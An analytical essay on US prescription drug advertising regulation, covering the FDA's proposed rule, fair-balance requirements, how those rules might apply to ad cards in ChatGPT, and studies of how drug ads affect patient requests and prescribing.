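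The FDA has no permanent commissioner to see the rule through. On 18 November, Gardner (2026) reported in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* that the White House had withdrawn Heidi Overton's nomination and that a Democratic-controlled Congress would probably decide on the next commissioner. Analysts didn't expect this to disrupt the agency. Drug advertising has critics in both parties, so a change of leadership wouldn't necessarily end the effort.

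### Would the rule amount to a ban?

Critics say that it would, at least on television and radio. A brief summary often runs to several pages. As an illustration, suppose one contains 1,500 words and an announcer reads 150 words a minute:

1,500 / 150 = 10 minutes

A company would have to buy twenty 30-second slots just to read the summary. Levy and Wasserstein argue in *Coming Soon* (2026) that this would make most broadcast ads too expensive to run. HHS itself says that broadcast drug ads were rare before 1997 because the safety information took so long to read, which supports their argument. Zywicki also quotes the FDA as expecting "a decrease or cessation of product advertising".

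The administration denies that the change would be a ban. HHS says that companies could still advertise under the standards that applied before 1997, and that the information is factual and already required by law. This reasonably describes the legal position, but in practice the change would probably come close to banning drug ads on television and radio. HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has previously called for an outright ban. Magazine ads could continue because they already include the brief summary.

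Another objection is that viewers may learn less from a complete list of risks than from a short one. Levy and Wasserstein note that the FDA once "strongly" advised companies against copying the full risk sections of the labelling into consumer print ads. It wanted them to focus on the most important risks and explain them clearly. If a shorter list helps readers, who can study the page, it presumably helps television viewers even more, since they usually can't slow the announcer down.

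Levy, with Koblitz and Wasserstein, also argued in *HPM Fact Sheet* (2025) that adequate provision isn't a loophole, because broadcast ads must already state the major risks and balance them against the benefits. They are right that HHS's description makes the ads sound less informative than they are. But viewers who want the rest of the information have to find it themselves, and the FDA has good reason to ask how many do.

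### The petition for a complete ban

Public Citizen thinks the FDA should go further. Its *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* (2026), dated 23 July, asks the agency to prohibit all consumer advertising of prescription drugs. The FDA accepted the petition for filing on 11 August. Myrill (2026), an FDA official, wrote in the acknowledgement letter that this was a procedural step and implied nothing about the agency's eventual decision. In October, Public Citizen's newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, called the FDA's efforts over the previous year "disappointing".

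The petition argues that better enforcement can't solve the problem. A misleading ad may run for months or years before the FDA writes to the company. There are too many online ads for officials to check, and Public Citizen expects personalised ads written by AI to make the task harder. The petition also argues that emotional appeals mislead people even when an ad follows every rule.

The point about timing is a good one, but there is a less drastic remedy for television. In their letter of 31 March, Senators Dick Durbin and Roger Marshall (2026) praised the new enforcement and pressed for the FDA to also review commercials before they run, using the power Congress gave it in 2007. That power covers only television, so this wouldn't help with digital ads.

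The petition's legal basis looks weaker. Public Citizen relies on the section of the law that sets out what a drug ad must contain. But that section also requires published consumer ads to carry a specific sentence encouraging people to report side effects to the FDA. Congress evidently expected such ads to exist, so it is hard to read the section as permission to ban them. Several members of Congress have introduced bills to ban consumer drug ads. A new law would avoid this difficulty but would still face a First Amendment challenge.

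The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, opposes further limits. It told Axios in April that advertising gives patients research-based information and leaves them better informed about their treatment options.

### Countries that forbid the ads

Nearly every other developed country prohibits ads that promote a prescription drug to the public. New Zealand is usually cited as the exception, and an FDA (2008) consumer article called it the only other developed nation that allows such ads.

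In the European Union, Directive 2001/83/EC requires member states to ban public advertising of prescription medicines, except for vaccination campaigns that the authorities have approved. Companies may also give the public information about a disease, as long as they don't refer to a medicine, even indirectly. The United Kingdom kept its own ban after leaving the EU, and Australia has one too.

Canada is less strict than people usually say, because companies may run reminder ads, though not product-claim ads. A national ban also doesn't completely protect Canadians, who see American drug ads on television and online.

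New Zealand, the other country that allows these ads, never banned them. Its advertising industry runs a scheme that checks medicine ads before publication, whereas American companies can usually publish before hearing from the FDA.

Public Citizen says there is no evidence that bans on advertising drugs to the public have harmed health in the countries that have them. That counts against the claim that patients need the ads, but it doesn't show that a ban improves health, since these countries differ from the United States in many other ways.

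OpenAI's general ban on healthcare ads outside the United States is stricter than some of these laws, since a disease-awareness campaign that mentioned no medicine could be legal in the EU.

### The next new medium

Television drug advertising grew under an exception that the FDA had written before drug companies advertised to the public. The FDA did not set detailed standards for presenting risks until 26 years after its 1997 guidance, when much of the advertising money was already moving online.

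The FDA published draft guidance on internet promotion in 2014 and, according to Public Citizen, hasn't updated it since. The agency now plans to change the broadcasting rule, but it is unclear whether the change would apply to digital ads. The regulation refers to media such as radio and television, but the News/Media Alliance's *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* says digital advertisers rely on adequate provision too. If the new rule covers only broadcasting, companies will have another reason to move their budgets online, as Latham & Watkins expects some to do.

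In September 2025, HHS included "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions" among the promotional activities it wanted the FDA to oversee. Ten months later, Public Citizen said the FDA still hadn't extended its oversight to AI-generated health content. By then, ChatGPT was showing ads and OpenAI had begun to accept health advertisers.

Rules introduced late are also harder to pass, because more businesses depend on the advertising by then. Radio Ink reports that drug companies and pharmacies spent $151 million on AM and FM radio in 2022, 59% more than in 2018. They were also network radio's largest advertising category over that period. Broadcasters now have a strong reason to oppose the FDA's plan. OpenAI doesn't yet have the same reason to oppose a rule on drug-brand ads in chat, because it doesn't sell those ads.

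## Fair balance and the advertisement in a chat

If OpenAI accepted ads for drug brands, the FDA's fair-balance rule would require each ad to balance the drug's risks and benefits. The rule works reasonably well for a magazine page or a television commercial, where the company controls everything in the ad. But an ad card in a chat has only a few lines of text, sits beneath an answer that the advertiser didn't write, and comes with a menu option for asking the assistant about the ad.

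### What fair balance requires

The fair balance rule comes from *21 CFR Part 202*, the FDA's regulation on prescription drug advertising. An ad lacks fair balance if it details a drug's effectiveness without summarizing the side effects and contraindications. It complies if the risk information is "comparable in depth and detail" with the claims. An ad may also be misleading if the drug's risks are harder to notice or read than its benefits, based on factors such as headlines, layout, contrast and white space.

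The amount of risk information a company must include therefore depends on how much it claims. The ad must also be balanced throughout, so an accurate statement of risks in one part doesn't correct a misleading claim in another.

People often confuse fair balance with three related tests.

| Test | What an official checks | Is a link enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair balance | Whether risks get comparable detail and prominence to benefits | No |
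| Brief summary | Whether the ad discloses the labelled side effects and contraindications relevant to the advertised use | Possibly, in a very short online ad |
| Adequate provision | Whether the audience of a broadcast ad can easily get the full labelling | Only as one of several routes |
| Overall impression | What an ordinary person would conclude from the whole ad | No |

An ad can meet the disclosure requirements and still lack fair balance. A magazine ad might print a complete brief summary on its second page but present only benefits on its first. A television ad that makes adequate provision still has to balance its claims.

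Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) summarises several letters from early 2026 in which the FDA relied on an ad's overall impression, in some cases even though the ad contained the relevant facts. A commercial for Neffy, an adrenaline nasal spray for severe allergic reactions, said "Goodbye, needle fear". It also said that further emergency treatment might include injections, but the FDA found that this didn't correct the misleading message. A commercial for the bladder cancer drug Anktiva presented the risks after the screen had faded to black, which usually signals the end, and didn't tell viewers to keep watching. A podcast about the same drug left out the risks entirely.

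The FDA also objected to a commercial for the Wegovy weight-loss pill, saying that the ad's claims, taken together, would lead people to think the pill was better than similar injected drugs (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA cites Novo Nordisk for airing misleading Wegovy ad*).

Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print*, a column by three lawyers, argues that this is an old standard that the FDA now enforces more strongly. The lawyers advise companies to expect scrutiny of pacing, images and even user interface design. Viewers of the Anktiva commercial only had to wait a few seconds for the risks, but if an ad card puts them on the landing page, most people will never see them, because most people who see an ad don't click on it.

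### The search ads of 2009

The closest precedent for an ad card is the search ad of the late 2000s, which had room for three lines of text. In spring 2009, the FDA sent letters to 14 drug companies about search ads for 48 drugs, 19 of which carried boxed warnings. *How Do Restrictions on Advertising Affect Consumer Search?* (Chiou and Tucker, 2020) dates the letters to 26 March, but a later FDA document gives 2 April.

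The letter to Hoffmann-La Roche was typical. One of the company's ads, for the cancer drug Xeloda, invited people to "Learn About An Oral Chemotherapy Treatment For Colon Cancer". The FDA objected that the ad mentioned no risks, although Xeloda had a boxed warning. The ad also implied that the drug was approved for any colon cancer, when it was approved only for certain stages and circumstances, and it omitted the generic name. The ad linked to a website that did give the risks, but the FDA called the link "insufficient" to make up for the omission.

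Another of the ads was for Boniva, an osteoporosis drug. It gave the drug's names, offered a free trial and invited people to learn about postmenopausal osteoporosis. It never said that Boniva treats osteoporosis, but the FDA found that putting the drug's name next to the disease's name was enough to make or suggest a claim of effectiveness. In a chat, the disease's name could appear in the answer and the drug's name on the card just below it.

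Most companies responded by withdrawing their ads. One industry estimate put the immediate fall at 84%. In Chiou and Tucker's data, the share of the targeted companies' websites that bought search ads fell from about 50% in March to 10% in April. Other companies rewrote their ads. An ad for Cialis, Eli Lilly's drug for erectile dysfunction, might now say only "Official Site. Free Trial Voucher." That is close to a reminder ad, although the search would usually have made the drug's use obvious.

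### Where searchers went instead

Chiou and Tucker studied what people clicked on after the ads disappeared. They used four months of browsing data from around the date of the letters, collected by comScore, which tracked more than two million Americans. Their main sample covered 61 search terms for conditions and symptoms, such as "hypertension" and "hair loss", on the three largest search engines.

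They sorted 3,286 websites by type and estimated how an average site's share of clicks for a search term changed after the letters. The estimates allow for fixed differences between websites, search terms, search engines and months. The changes below are relative to the share of people who abandoned the search and tried another.

| Type of website | Change in share of clicks (percentage points) | Standard error |
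| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug companies that received letters | −0.71 | 0.40 |
| Foreign pharmacies, herbal remedies and marijuana advice | +0.53 | 0.24 |
| Forums and other content written by users | +0.41 | 0.21 |
| Government, university and non-profit sites | +0.37 | 0.19 |
| Other commercial sites | +0.28 | 0.17 |

Chiou and Tucker conclude that restricting one-sided ads doesn't necessarily lead people to more balanced information, and that sellers outside the FDA's control appear to have gained most. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for the second is weak. Government and non-profit sites gained too, and their gain differs from that of the unregulated sites by 0.16 points, less than the standard error of either estimate.

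They also looked at searches for medical devices, which the letters didn't affect, to check whether something else could have changed the clicks. They found no clear change, but this sample had only 1,284 observations, against 52,064 in the main one. Its estimate for unregulated sites was larger, at +0.9 points, but the standard error was 1.2, so the check can't rule out much.

When people searched for a drug by name, its website lost paid clicks but regained some of that traffic through ordinary search results. The ads therefore seem to have mattered more to people with a condition or symptom in mind than to those who already had a drug in mind. People who describe symptoms to an assistant are mostly in the first group.

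The study measures clicks, so it can't show whether anyone bought a herbal remedy or came to harm. It also covers only the short run. Chiou and Tucker say they were told that Google eventually found an ad format that satisfied the FDA, and that the drug ads returned.

ChatGPT's eligibility rules could have a similar effect on who gets ad space. OpenAI excludes drug brands but may accept supplements, so a seller with no duty of fair balance can win an auction that the maker of an approved drug can't enter. But someone using ChatGPT has read an answer before reaching the ad. If the answer is good, they're probably better informed than someone choosing from a page of links in 2009.

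### The 2014 draft guidance

The FDA took five years to explain how a company could write a short ad that complied. The FDA's *Internet/Social Media Platforms with Character Space Limitations* (2014) is draft guidance for formats such as search ads and tweets, which then had a limit of 140 characters. It doesn't cover web banners or product pages, because the FDA thought they had more room. If a company mentions a drug's benefit, the same message should also include:

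- the brand and generic names
- the approved use, with any important limits
- the most serious risks, which generally means everything in the boxed warning, all fatal or life-threatening risks and all contraindications
- a direct link to a page that contains only risk information

The risks should be about as prominent as the benefits. If there isn't room for both, the company "should reconsider using that platform" for the message.

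The FDA tested its advice on two invented drugs. NoFocus, for memory loss, had no boxed warning, and its most serious risk was seizures in people with a seizure disorder. A complete tweet for NoFocus took 134 of the 140 characters. Headhurtz, for headaches after a brain injury, had a boxed warning and two other potentially fatal risks. The FDA fitted these in by using a Google format that let advertisers add up to six links under an ad, each with its own text. It used three of the links for the risks and a fourth for the full safety information.

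The FDA never finished the guidance, which was still marked "Draft" and "Not for implementation" in a May 2026 copy of the agency's web page. According to RAPS's *Drug Marketing on Twitter*, the agency also planned a study of drug ads with limited space. Even final guidance wouldn't bind companies, but the fair-balance regulation does, whatever the length of the ad.

### Fitting a boxed warning on an ad card

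Zepbound, Eli Lilly's weight-loss injection, carries a boxed warning about thyroid tumours, which the drug causes in rats and might cause in people. In 2025, the FDA objected to a television special in which a Lilly spokesperson answered a question about serious long-term effects. BioSpace's *FDA's Ad Crackdown Targets Novo, Lilly's Oprah Special on GLP-1s* reports that the agency accused the spokesperson of playing down a risk in the boxed warning.

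The ad text below is roughly the shortest that would satisfy the 2014 draft. MEN 2 is an inherited condition that causes tumours in the glands.

| Purpose | Text | Characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names and use | Zepbound (tirzepatide) for weight loss in adults with obesity, with diet & exercise. | 84 |
| Boxed warning | Boxed warning: possible thyroid tumors, including cancer. | 57 |
| Contraindications | Not for people with MEN 2, a personal or family history of medullary thyroid cancer, or a serious allergy to tirzepatide. | 121 |
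| Other life-threatening risks | Pancreatitis and allergic reactions can be life-threatening. | 60 |

That comes to 325 characters with spaces between the sentences, and about a quarter of them describe the benefit. It wouldn't have fitted in two tweets. Even this version may be too short, since it doesn't explain MEN 2 and a cautious lawyer would probably add kidney injury.

OpenAI's help page doesn't give a character limit for ad cards, but 325 characters, or nearly 50 words, is a lot for the short text under a headline. OpenAI could make the card bigger. A chat has no natural limit on length, so the FDA might not accept that an ad card is short of space.

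The link would be a bigger obstacle, because an ad card has one landing page and the draft guidance calls for a direct link to a page that contains only risk information. That page could link to the main Zepbound site, but at the bids OpenAI suggests, Lilly would pay $3 to $5 each time someone clicked through to a list of side effects. The card's image would also be a problem, because a picture of someone looking slim and happy would promote the benefit without using any characters.

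Lilly couldn't avoid the problem with a reminder ad, because the FDA doesn't allow those for drugs with boxed warnings unless the ad only gives a price. Current ad cards could probably carry a compliant ad for a drug like NoFocus, but not one for Zepbound. This limit seems right, because it would keep out the drugs whose risks people most need to know about.

### Which health ads need no balance

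Most of the health ads that ChatGPT accepts don't have to be balanced, because the fair balance rule covers only prescription drugs. The FDA oversees the labelling of all drugs and medical devices, but the advertising only of prescription drugs and "restricted" devices, whose sale or use it limits. Most other health advertising falls to the FTC, which can enforce the ban on false advertising of food, drugs, devices and cosmetics (Davar, Habtemariam and Kracov, *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2023*, 2023).

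| Type of ad | Main agency for the ad | Must it state risks? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescription drug, with a claim | FDA | Yes |
| Reminder ad | FDA | No |
| Help-seeking ad | Usually FTC | No |
| Over-the-counter drug | FTC | No general rule |
| Dietary supplement | FTC | No general rule |
| Restricted device | FDA | Yes |
| Other medical device | FTC | No general rule |
| Telehealth company selling a prescription drug | Depends on its role | Unclear |

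Even without a general disclosure rule, the FTC can act against an ad that is deceptive because it omits an important fact. But the FTC has to show that the particular omission was misleading, whereas the maker of a prescription drug has to include the risks in its ads from the start.

An ad for a heartburn supplement could therefore promise comfort after meals without mentioning side effects or telling people who have trouble swallowing to see a doctor. An ad for a prescription reflux drug would have to give the drug's risks, even though its maker has also had to prove to the FDA that it works. This makes some sense because prescription drugs generally carry greater risks, but it leaves the products with the least evidence under some of the lightest disclosure rules.

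An ad for a restricted device must include a brief statement of the device's uses and relevant risks. The FDA notes that this rule applies to all such ads, with no exemption for reminder ads, which makes it stricter than the rule for drugs in that respect. Most advertised wearables and home tests are probably not restricted devices, so their makers wouldn't have this duty.

The FDA (2024) also describes a fourth kind of drug company promotion, which it calls institutional. The agency's invented example is an ad that shows only a company's name and the words "Seasonal allergies". It mentions no drug, so there are no drug risks to balance.

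The law is least settled for telehealth companies, which arrange online consultations and often also supply the medicine. The fair-balance regulation applies to a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor, and a company that only connects patients with prescribers may be none of these. Senators have complained of a "regulatory loophole" that lets telehealth companies promote prescription drugs without disclosing side effects, according to a later item listed with Pink Sheet's *FDA's Twitter Formula Allows Tweets About Products Without Excessive Risks* (2014).

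The FDA does pursue these companies on other grounds. In 2026, it cited more than two dozen of them for marketing unauthorised versions of weight-loss drugs, as RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations* reported. Telehealth isn't one of the nine health categories OpenAI lists.

### When the assistant describes the drug

Suppose the man with heartburn sees an ad card from a drug company's reflux-awareness campaign. The card doesn't name a drug, so it doesn't need risk information. He selects "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu and asks what the company makes for reflux. The assistant names a prescription drug and says it relieves heartburn and helps the esophagus heal, but doesn't mention any risks.

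If the company had printed those sentences on the card, it would have broken the fair-balance rule. The argument that nobody has broken it here goes as follows:

1. Fair balance applies only to ads that a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or causes someone else to issue.
2. OpenAI isn't the drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor.
3. The manufacturer didn't write the reply.
4. The manufacturer didn't cause OpenAI to produce it.
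5. So nobody owes fair balance for the reply.

The regulation's text supports the limit to drug companies. It covers an ad "issued or caused to be issued by the manufacturer, packer, or distributor", and the penalty is that the responsible company's stocks of the drug become misbranded. OpenAI has no stocks of the drug. OpenAI also says that advertisers have no influence on what ChatGPT says about their ads. If that's true, the drug company didn't write the reply.

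The weak point is the claim that the manufacturer didn't cause the reply. In one sense it plainly did, because the man wouldn't have asked without the ad. But that sense is too broad, because it would make a company responsible for whatever a pharmacist says to a customer who brings in a magazine ad.

The FDA has held drug companies responsible for other people's words when the speakers had closer ties to the company than ChatGPT has to its advertisers. The television special that led the FDA to object to the Lilly spokesperson's answer also prompted a letter to Novo Nordisk, in which the FDA (2025) noted that the programme featured two paid consultants and a Novo Nordisk executive. In December 2026, RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* reported that the FDA had sent the drug company Arcutis a letter about its spokesperson, the gymnast Simone Biles,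 who had described a drug's benefits on television without its risks. In both cases the speakers represented the company, whereas an advertiser on ChatGPT pays OpenAI only to show a card.

Under another FDA draft from 2014, drug companies have no obligation to correct misinformation that independent third parties publish about their products online, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Two Draft Guidance Documents Relating to Internet and Social Media* (2014). A company could therefore know that ChatGPT tends to leave out a drug's risks and not correct the omission. The FDA could argue that a business isn't independent of a company that pays it to carry ads, but that would extend the rule.

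The answer would change if the company did more:

- If the card said "Ask ChatGPT about new reflux treatments", the company would have invited the reply, and the FDA could reasonably say that it caused it.
- If the company paid to have its own text included in the material the model draws on, the reply would be in-answer promotion, and the case for responsibility would be much stronger.
- If the man used the ad to message the company and its own chatbot replied, the company would be issuing the promotion itself and would owe fair balance.

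For an ordinary ad card, however, the argument holds, and nobody is required to provide fair balance for what the assistant says. General consumer protection law would still prohibit OpenAI from deceiving people. A good assistant would mention the risks even without a rule requiring it, but the man has no legal guarantee that his will.

Answer independence therefore protects the man from a reply shaped by the advertiser, but it also takes the reply outside the rule that would have required it to disclose the drug's risks. Fair balance would also be hard to apply to the reply. Drug companies must send the FDA their promotional material when they first use it, and the agency faulted Anktiva's maker for not submitting its podcast. A company can't submit a reply that ChatGPT hasn't written yet and may word differently for the next person.

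### A disease ad beneath a drug's name

The same problem can arise before the man asks anything about the ad. Suppose ChatGPT's answer about reflux names a prescription drug and explains what it does, and a reflux-awareness ad from the drug's maker appears directly below. Although the ad names no drug and the answer isn't an ad, the man sees the drug's name, its use and its maker's advice to see a doctor together.

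The 2009 letters and the emphasis on overall impression suggest that the FDA could treat the combination as a drug ad. The Boniva ad made its claim only by placing a drug beside a disease. The FDA's 2014 draft also cites *Kordel v. United States*, a 1948 Supreme Court case, which held that written material can count as part of a drug's labelling without being attached to it, because the relationship between the texts is what matters. But Kordel had supplied both the pamphlets and the products, and Roche wrote the whole Boniva ad, whereas the reflux campaign supplied only half of what the man sees.

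The answer should therefore depend largely on whether the company arranged the combination. If it used its own drug's name as a context hint, it was asking OpenAI to put the ad in conversations about that drug, and the FDA would have a good case for requiring fair balance. If its hint was only "heartburn after meals", the match looks more like a coincidence.

Automated targeting makes that distinction less clear. An ad system optimized for clicks might start placing reflux-awareness ads beneath answers that name the sponsor's drug because they get the most clicks there, even if nobody at the sponsor asked for it. The sponsor could try to prevent this by adding the drug's name to its list of Negative Phrases, if OpenAI checks those against the answer as well as the user's messages. A sponsor that had this option and didn't use it would find it harder to claim that the placement was accidental.

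## What drug advertising does to patients and prescribing

The fair-balance rule is based on the assumption that a one-sided ad can lead people to take a medicine they don't need. Researchers have studied for decades whether drug ads, mostly those on television, have this effect. ChatGPT has carried ads only since February 2026, and prescription and insurance records take years to build up, so evidence on how chat ads affect people's health is probably years away. Until then, the television studies are the best guide, but some of their findings depend on the requirement that a doctor sign the prescription.

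A drug ad changes treatment only if a viewer takes an interest and asks about the drug, a doctor agrees to prescribe it, and the patient takes it. Most studies cover only one or two of these steps.

### From the ad to the request

In *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions*, Eisenberg, Singh and Sood (2022) showed five minutes of real television commercials to 2,874 Americans at risk of cardiovascular disease. They randomly assigned a third to see ads for things like consumer electronics, a third to see ads for four heart drugs, and a third to see the heart drug ads with prices added.

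The drug ads made people a little more open to looking a drug up online. The share who called this "very unlikely" fell by about 6 percentage points, and the share who called it "very likely" rose by about 2. People also became more willing to switch medicines, though the "very likely" group grew by only 0.4 points. The ads had no clear effect on whether people intended to ask a doctor about the drug. They also didn't make people less inclined to exercise or eat well, a common worry about drug advertising. Adding the prices had no measurable effect.

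Even these small shifts are uncertain, because the researchers tested many outcomes and, after correcting for that, could no longer confidently call the results statistically significant. Participants also didn't need to have the conditions the drugs treat. One of the four drugs, Entresto, is for heart failure, so a viewer who was only overweight had little reason to ask a doctor about it. An ad chosen to match someone's symptoms might have a larger effect.

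Evidence on newer media is thinner. Willis, Tham and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Students and Clinicians' Perceptions of Social Media Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*, asked people in Colorado and Missouri how often patients requested drugs they had seen on social media. Respondents who saw patients both online and in person reported more requests than those who worked only in person (averages of 3.15 and 2.64 on a five-point scale). Weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy were the most requested. But 85 of the 98 respondents were medical students, and only eight were fully qualified doctors or nurse practitioners, so the survey justifies little more than a proper study of online consultations.

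### What doctors do when patients ask

The best evidence on patients' requests for drugs comes from a randomised trial. In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) sent actors posing as patients on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in California and New York State. The doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors, and they suspected that a patient was an actor in only 13% of visits.

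Some actors described major depression, which doctors often leave untreated. Others described an adjustment disorder, a period of low mood brought on by events, for which the case for an antidepressant is much weaker. In about a third of the visits, the actor asked by name for Paxil, a heavily advertised antidepressant. In another third, the actor asked about medicine in general, and in the rest, the actor made no request. The table gives the share of visits that ended with a prescription for any antidepressant.

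| Actor's request | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 10% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |

Asking for medication clearly made doctors more likely to prescribe it, whether or not the patient needed it. It also improved care for the actors portraying major depression. Minimally acceptable care meant at least one of an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist, or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Among these actors, doctors offered it to 56% of those who asked for nothing, 90% of those who asked for Paxil and 98% of those who made a general request.

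The kind of request seems to matter too. Asking for Paxil raised prescribing by 22 percentage points for major depression and by 45 for adjustment disorder. If equal numbers of patients with each condition asked for it, about two-thirds of the extra prescriptions would go to those with adjustment disorder, who probably didn't need them. General requests raised prescribing by 45 points for major depression and 29 for adjustment disorder, so with the same mix of patients, most of the extra prescriptions would go to people with major depression. Each group had only about 50 visits, so the comparison between the two kinds of request is less certain than the effect of asking at all.

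Among the actors playing patients with adjustment disorder who asked for Paxil and got an antidepressant, about two-thirds got Paxil and the rest got a different one, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. The requests also affected diagnosis. Doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis for 50% of the actors with adjustment disorder who asked for medicine, against 18% of those who didn't, according to a news release from NIH, the US government's medical research agency. The request may have prompted a closer look, or the doctor may have needed a diagnosis to justify the prescription.

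The trial starts with a patient's request, so it doesn't measure how many people go to the doctor because of an ad, or how many of those people have major depression.

### Following the ads through prescription records

Comparing sales in places with many ads and places with few doesn't answer that either, because companies may advertise most where they already expect to sell most. Economists have therefore looked for changes in advertising that weren't caused by expected sales.

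*Ask Your Doctor?* (Sinkinson and Starc, 2017) used the 2008 US elections to study the effects of advertising for statins, which lower cholesterol. Political campaigns bought so much television time in contested states that they pushed out statin ads. Political ads surged in New Hampshire and Iowa in January and in Indiana in May. The maker of Lipitor, a statin, also stopped its ad campaign from April to August, after Congress and others objected that it was misleading. That helped the researchers separate the effect of a drug's own ads from the effect of a rival's.

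*Prescription Drug Advertising and Drug Utilization* (Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood, 2023) uses the launch of Medicare Part D to study the effects of drug advertising. Part D gave older Americans insurance for prescription drugs from January 2006, and drug companies responded by advertising more in areas with many older people. Younger residents of those areas saw the extra ads without getting the new insurance, so the study examined their prescriptions to separate the effect of the ads from that of the insurance.

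Shapiro (2022), in *Promoting Wellness or Waste?*, compared neighbours on opposite sides of borders between television markets, who can live similar lives but see different numbers of antidepressant ads.

| Study | Drugs | Estimated effect of 10% more advertising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sinkinson and Starc | Statins | 0.8% more revenue for the advertised drug |
| Alpert and colleagues | Advertised drugs for chronic conditions | 5.4% more prescriptions |
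| Shapiro | Antidepressants | 0.3% more new prescriptions |

All three estimates are positive, but they differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Alpert and colleagues counted how often people viewed the ads, and their estimate falls to 2.3% for a 10% rise in advertising spending. They also studied a large, permanent increase, whereas the election ads displaced statin ads for only a few weeks or months.

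Some of the Part D effect may have causes other than advertising. Alpert and colleagues found that prescriptions for types of drug that companies didn't advertise rose by 1.3% in the areas with more older people, compared with 8.2% for advertised types. Using this and a similar comparison to allow for those other causes, they put the lowest plausible figure at 3.4% instead of 5.4%.

Advertising can also fail to increase a drug's use. Law, Majumdar and Soumerai (2008), in *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising on use of etanercept*, studied American ads that reached Canada. English-speaking Canadians watched far more foreign television than French speakers did, so they compared the mainly English-speaking provinces with Quebec. They found no effect on the use of two of three heavily advertised drugs, an arthritis injection and an allergy spray.

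Prescriptions for the third, tegaserod, rose by 42%. It was the only drug approved in Canada for a specific form of irritable bowel syndrome. Within two years the difference between the provinces had disappeared, although the ads continued. About 17 people had to take tegaserod for one to get some improvement in symptoms, so many who tried it probably stopped taking it. Its maker later withdrew it over concerns about its safety for the heart.

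### Who gets the extra prescriptions

Most of the increase comes from people who weren't taking anything before. Alpert and colleagues attribute about 70% of it to new patients and 30% to existing patients taking their medicine more regularly. Sinkinson and Starc found that new patients accounted for nearly all of the effect on statins.

A good part of the increase also goes to unadvertised drugs. Alpert and colleagues found that more advertising raised the use of cheaper generic drugs in the same class. An earlier study, *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* (Shapiro, 2018), found that antidepressant ads increased demand for rival brands. Statins were a partial exception. Ads for Lipitor and Crestor each took customers from the other drug, but they still increased the use of unadvertised statins.

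Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #23* gives two reasons for this. A drug ad has to explain the condition, so viewers may recognise their problem without remembering the brand. They then have to see a doctor, who decides what to prescribe.

However, Alpert and colleagues estimate that about 32% of people who started treatment because of advertising took their medicine regularly, compared with 63% of existing patients. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that some of the new patients had milder illness or less need of the drug. Someone who starts a long-term medicine and soon stops bears the cost and the early side effects but gets little of the benefit.

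It is less clear whether ads help existing patients stay on their medication. Alpert and colleagues found that they did, Sinkinson and Starc found almost no effect, and Shapiro's 2022 study found none. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Drug Ads Can Help Patients Get Access to Treatment*, an earlier version of Shapiro's study found slightly fewer refills, possibly because repeatedly hearing the side effects put people off.

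### Whether the extra treatment is worth having

Statin advertising probably benefits patients' health. Sinkinson and Starc estimated that without statin ads in 2008, 636,500 fewer Americans would have started taking a statin. Using other research on how well statins work, they calculated that treating this many new patients would prevent about 7,500 heart attacks.

They also estimated the cost of each additional year of healthy life. Companies spent $135 million on statin ads that year:

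$135,000,000 / 636,500 = $212 per new patient

Each new patient gains an estimated 0.22 healthy years, so the ads cost about $964 per healthy year. Treatment adds $5,667, for a total of $6,631, far below the $75,000 to $100,000 that economists often assign to a healthy year.

The number of heart attacks is estimated rather than observed, and the estimate assumes that people who start a statin because of an ad benefit as much as other patients. They won't if they are only half as likely to take it regularly, but the cost is low enough to leave plenty of room for error. Sinkinson and Starc warn that ads for less effective drugs, or for drugs with serious side effects, may not have the same value.

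Shapiro's estimate for antidepressants is even more favourable. A 10% increase in advertising led to $32 million in new prescriptions and reduced absence from work by an amount worth about $770 million, or $24 for every dollar of prescriptions. Few treatments have such a high return, so the size of the effect needs confirming before anyone relies on it. Shapiro also found no increase in adverse effects, which is evidence against the idea that the ads mainly bring in people who shouldn't be taking the drugs.

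Critics can point to which drugs companies choose to advertise. Patel, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Frequently Marketed Using Direct-to-Consumer Television Advertising*, studied the drugs with the most television advertising in the United States between 2015 and 2021. Public agencies in Canada, France and Germany had rated 73 of them against existing treatments. At least one agency rated 20 of the 73 (27%) as having moderate or greater added value. Companies spent $22.3 billion advertising the rated drugs, including $15.9 billion on the other 53. The study used each drug's most favourable rating, so it may overstate the drugs' value. Patel and colleagues suggest that doctors will prescribe a clearly better drug without any advertising, so companies have more reason to promote the others.

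This is compatible with the statin study because the two measure value against different alternatives. The agencies asked whether a drug was better than other treatments, while the economists asked whether an ad led untreated people to get treatment. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, was one of the most heavily advertised drugs in the low-value group. It may be little better than other ways of quitting, but someone who would otherwise have kept smoking could benefit greatly from it.

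An ad for a drug of low added value can help someone who would otherwise go untreated, but it wastes money if it moves someone from a cheap drug to an expensive one that works no better. The natural experiments suggest that the first effect has been larger for common conditions with generic drugs available. They provide less evidence about the newer drugs that companies now advertise. About a third of the 81 drugs on Patel and colleagues' full list act on the immune system, and for these, doctors may have fewer cheap alternatives.

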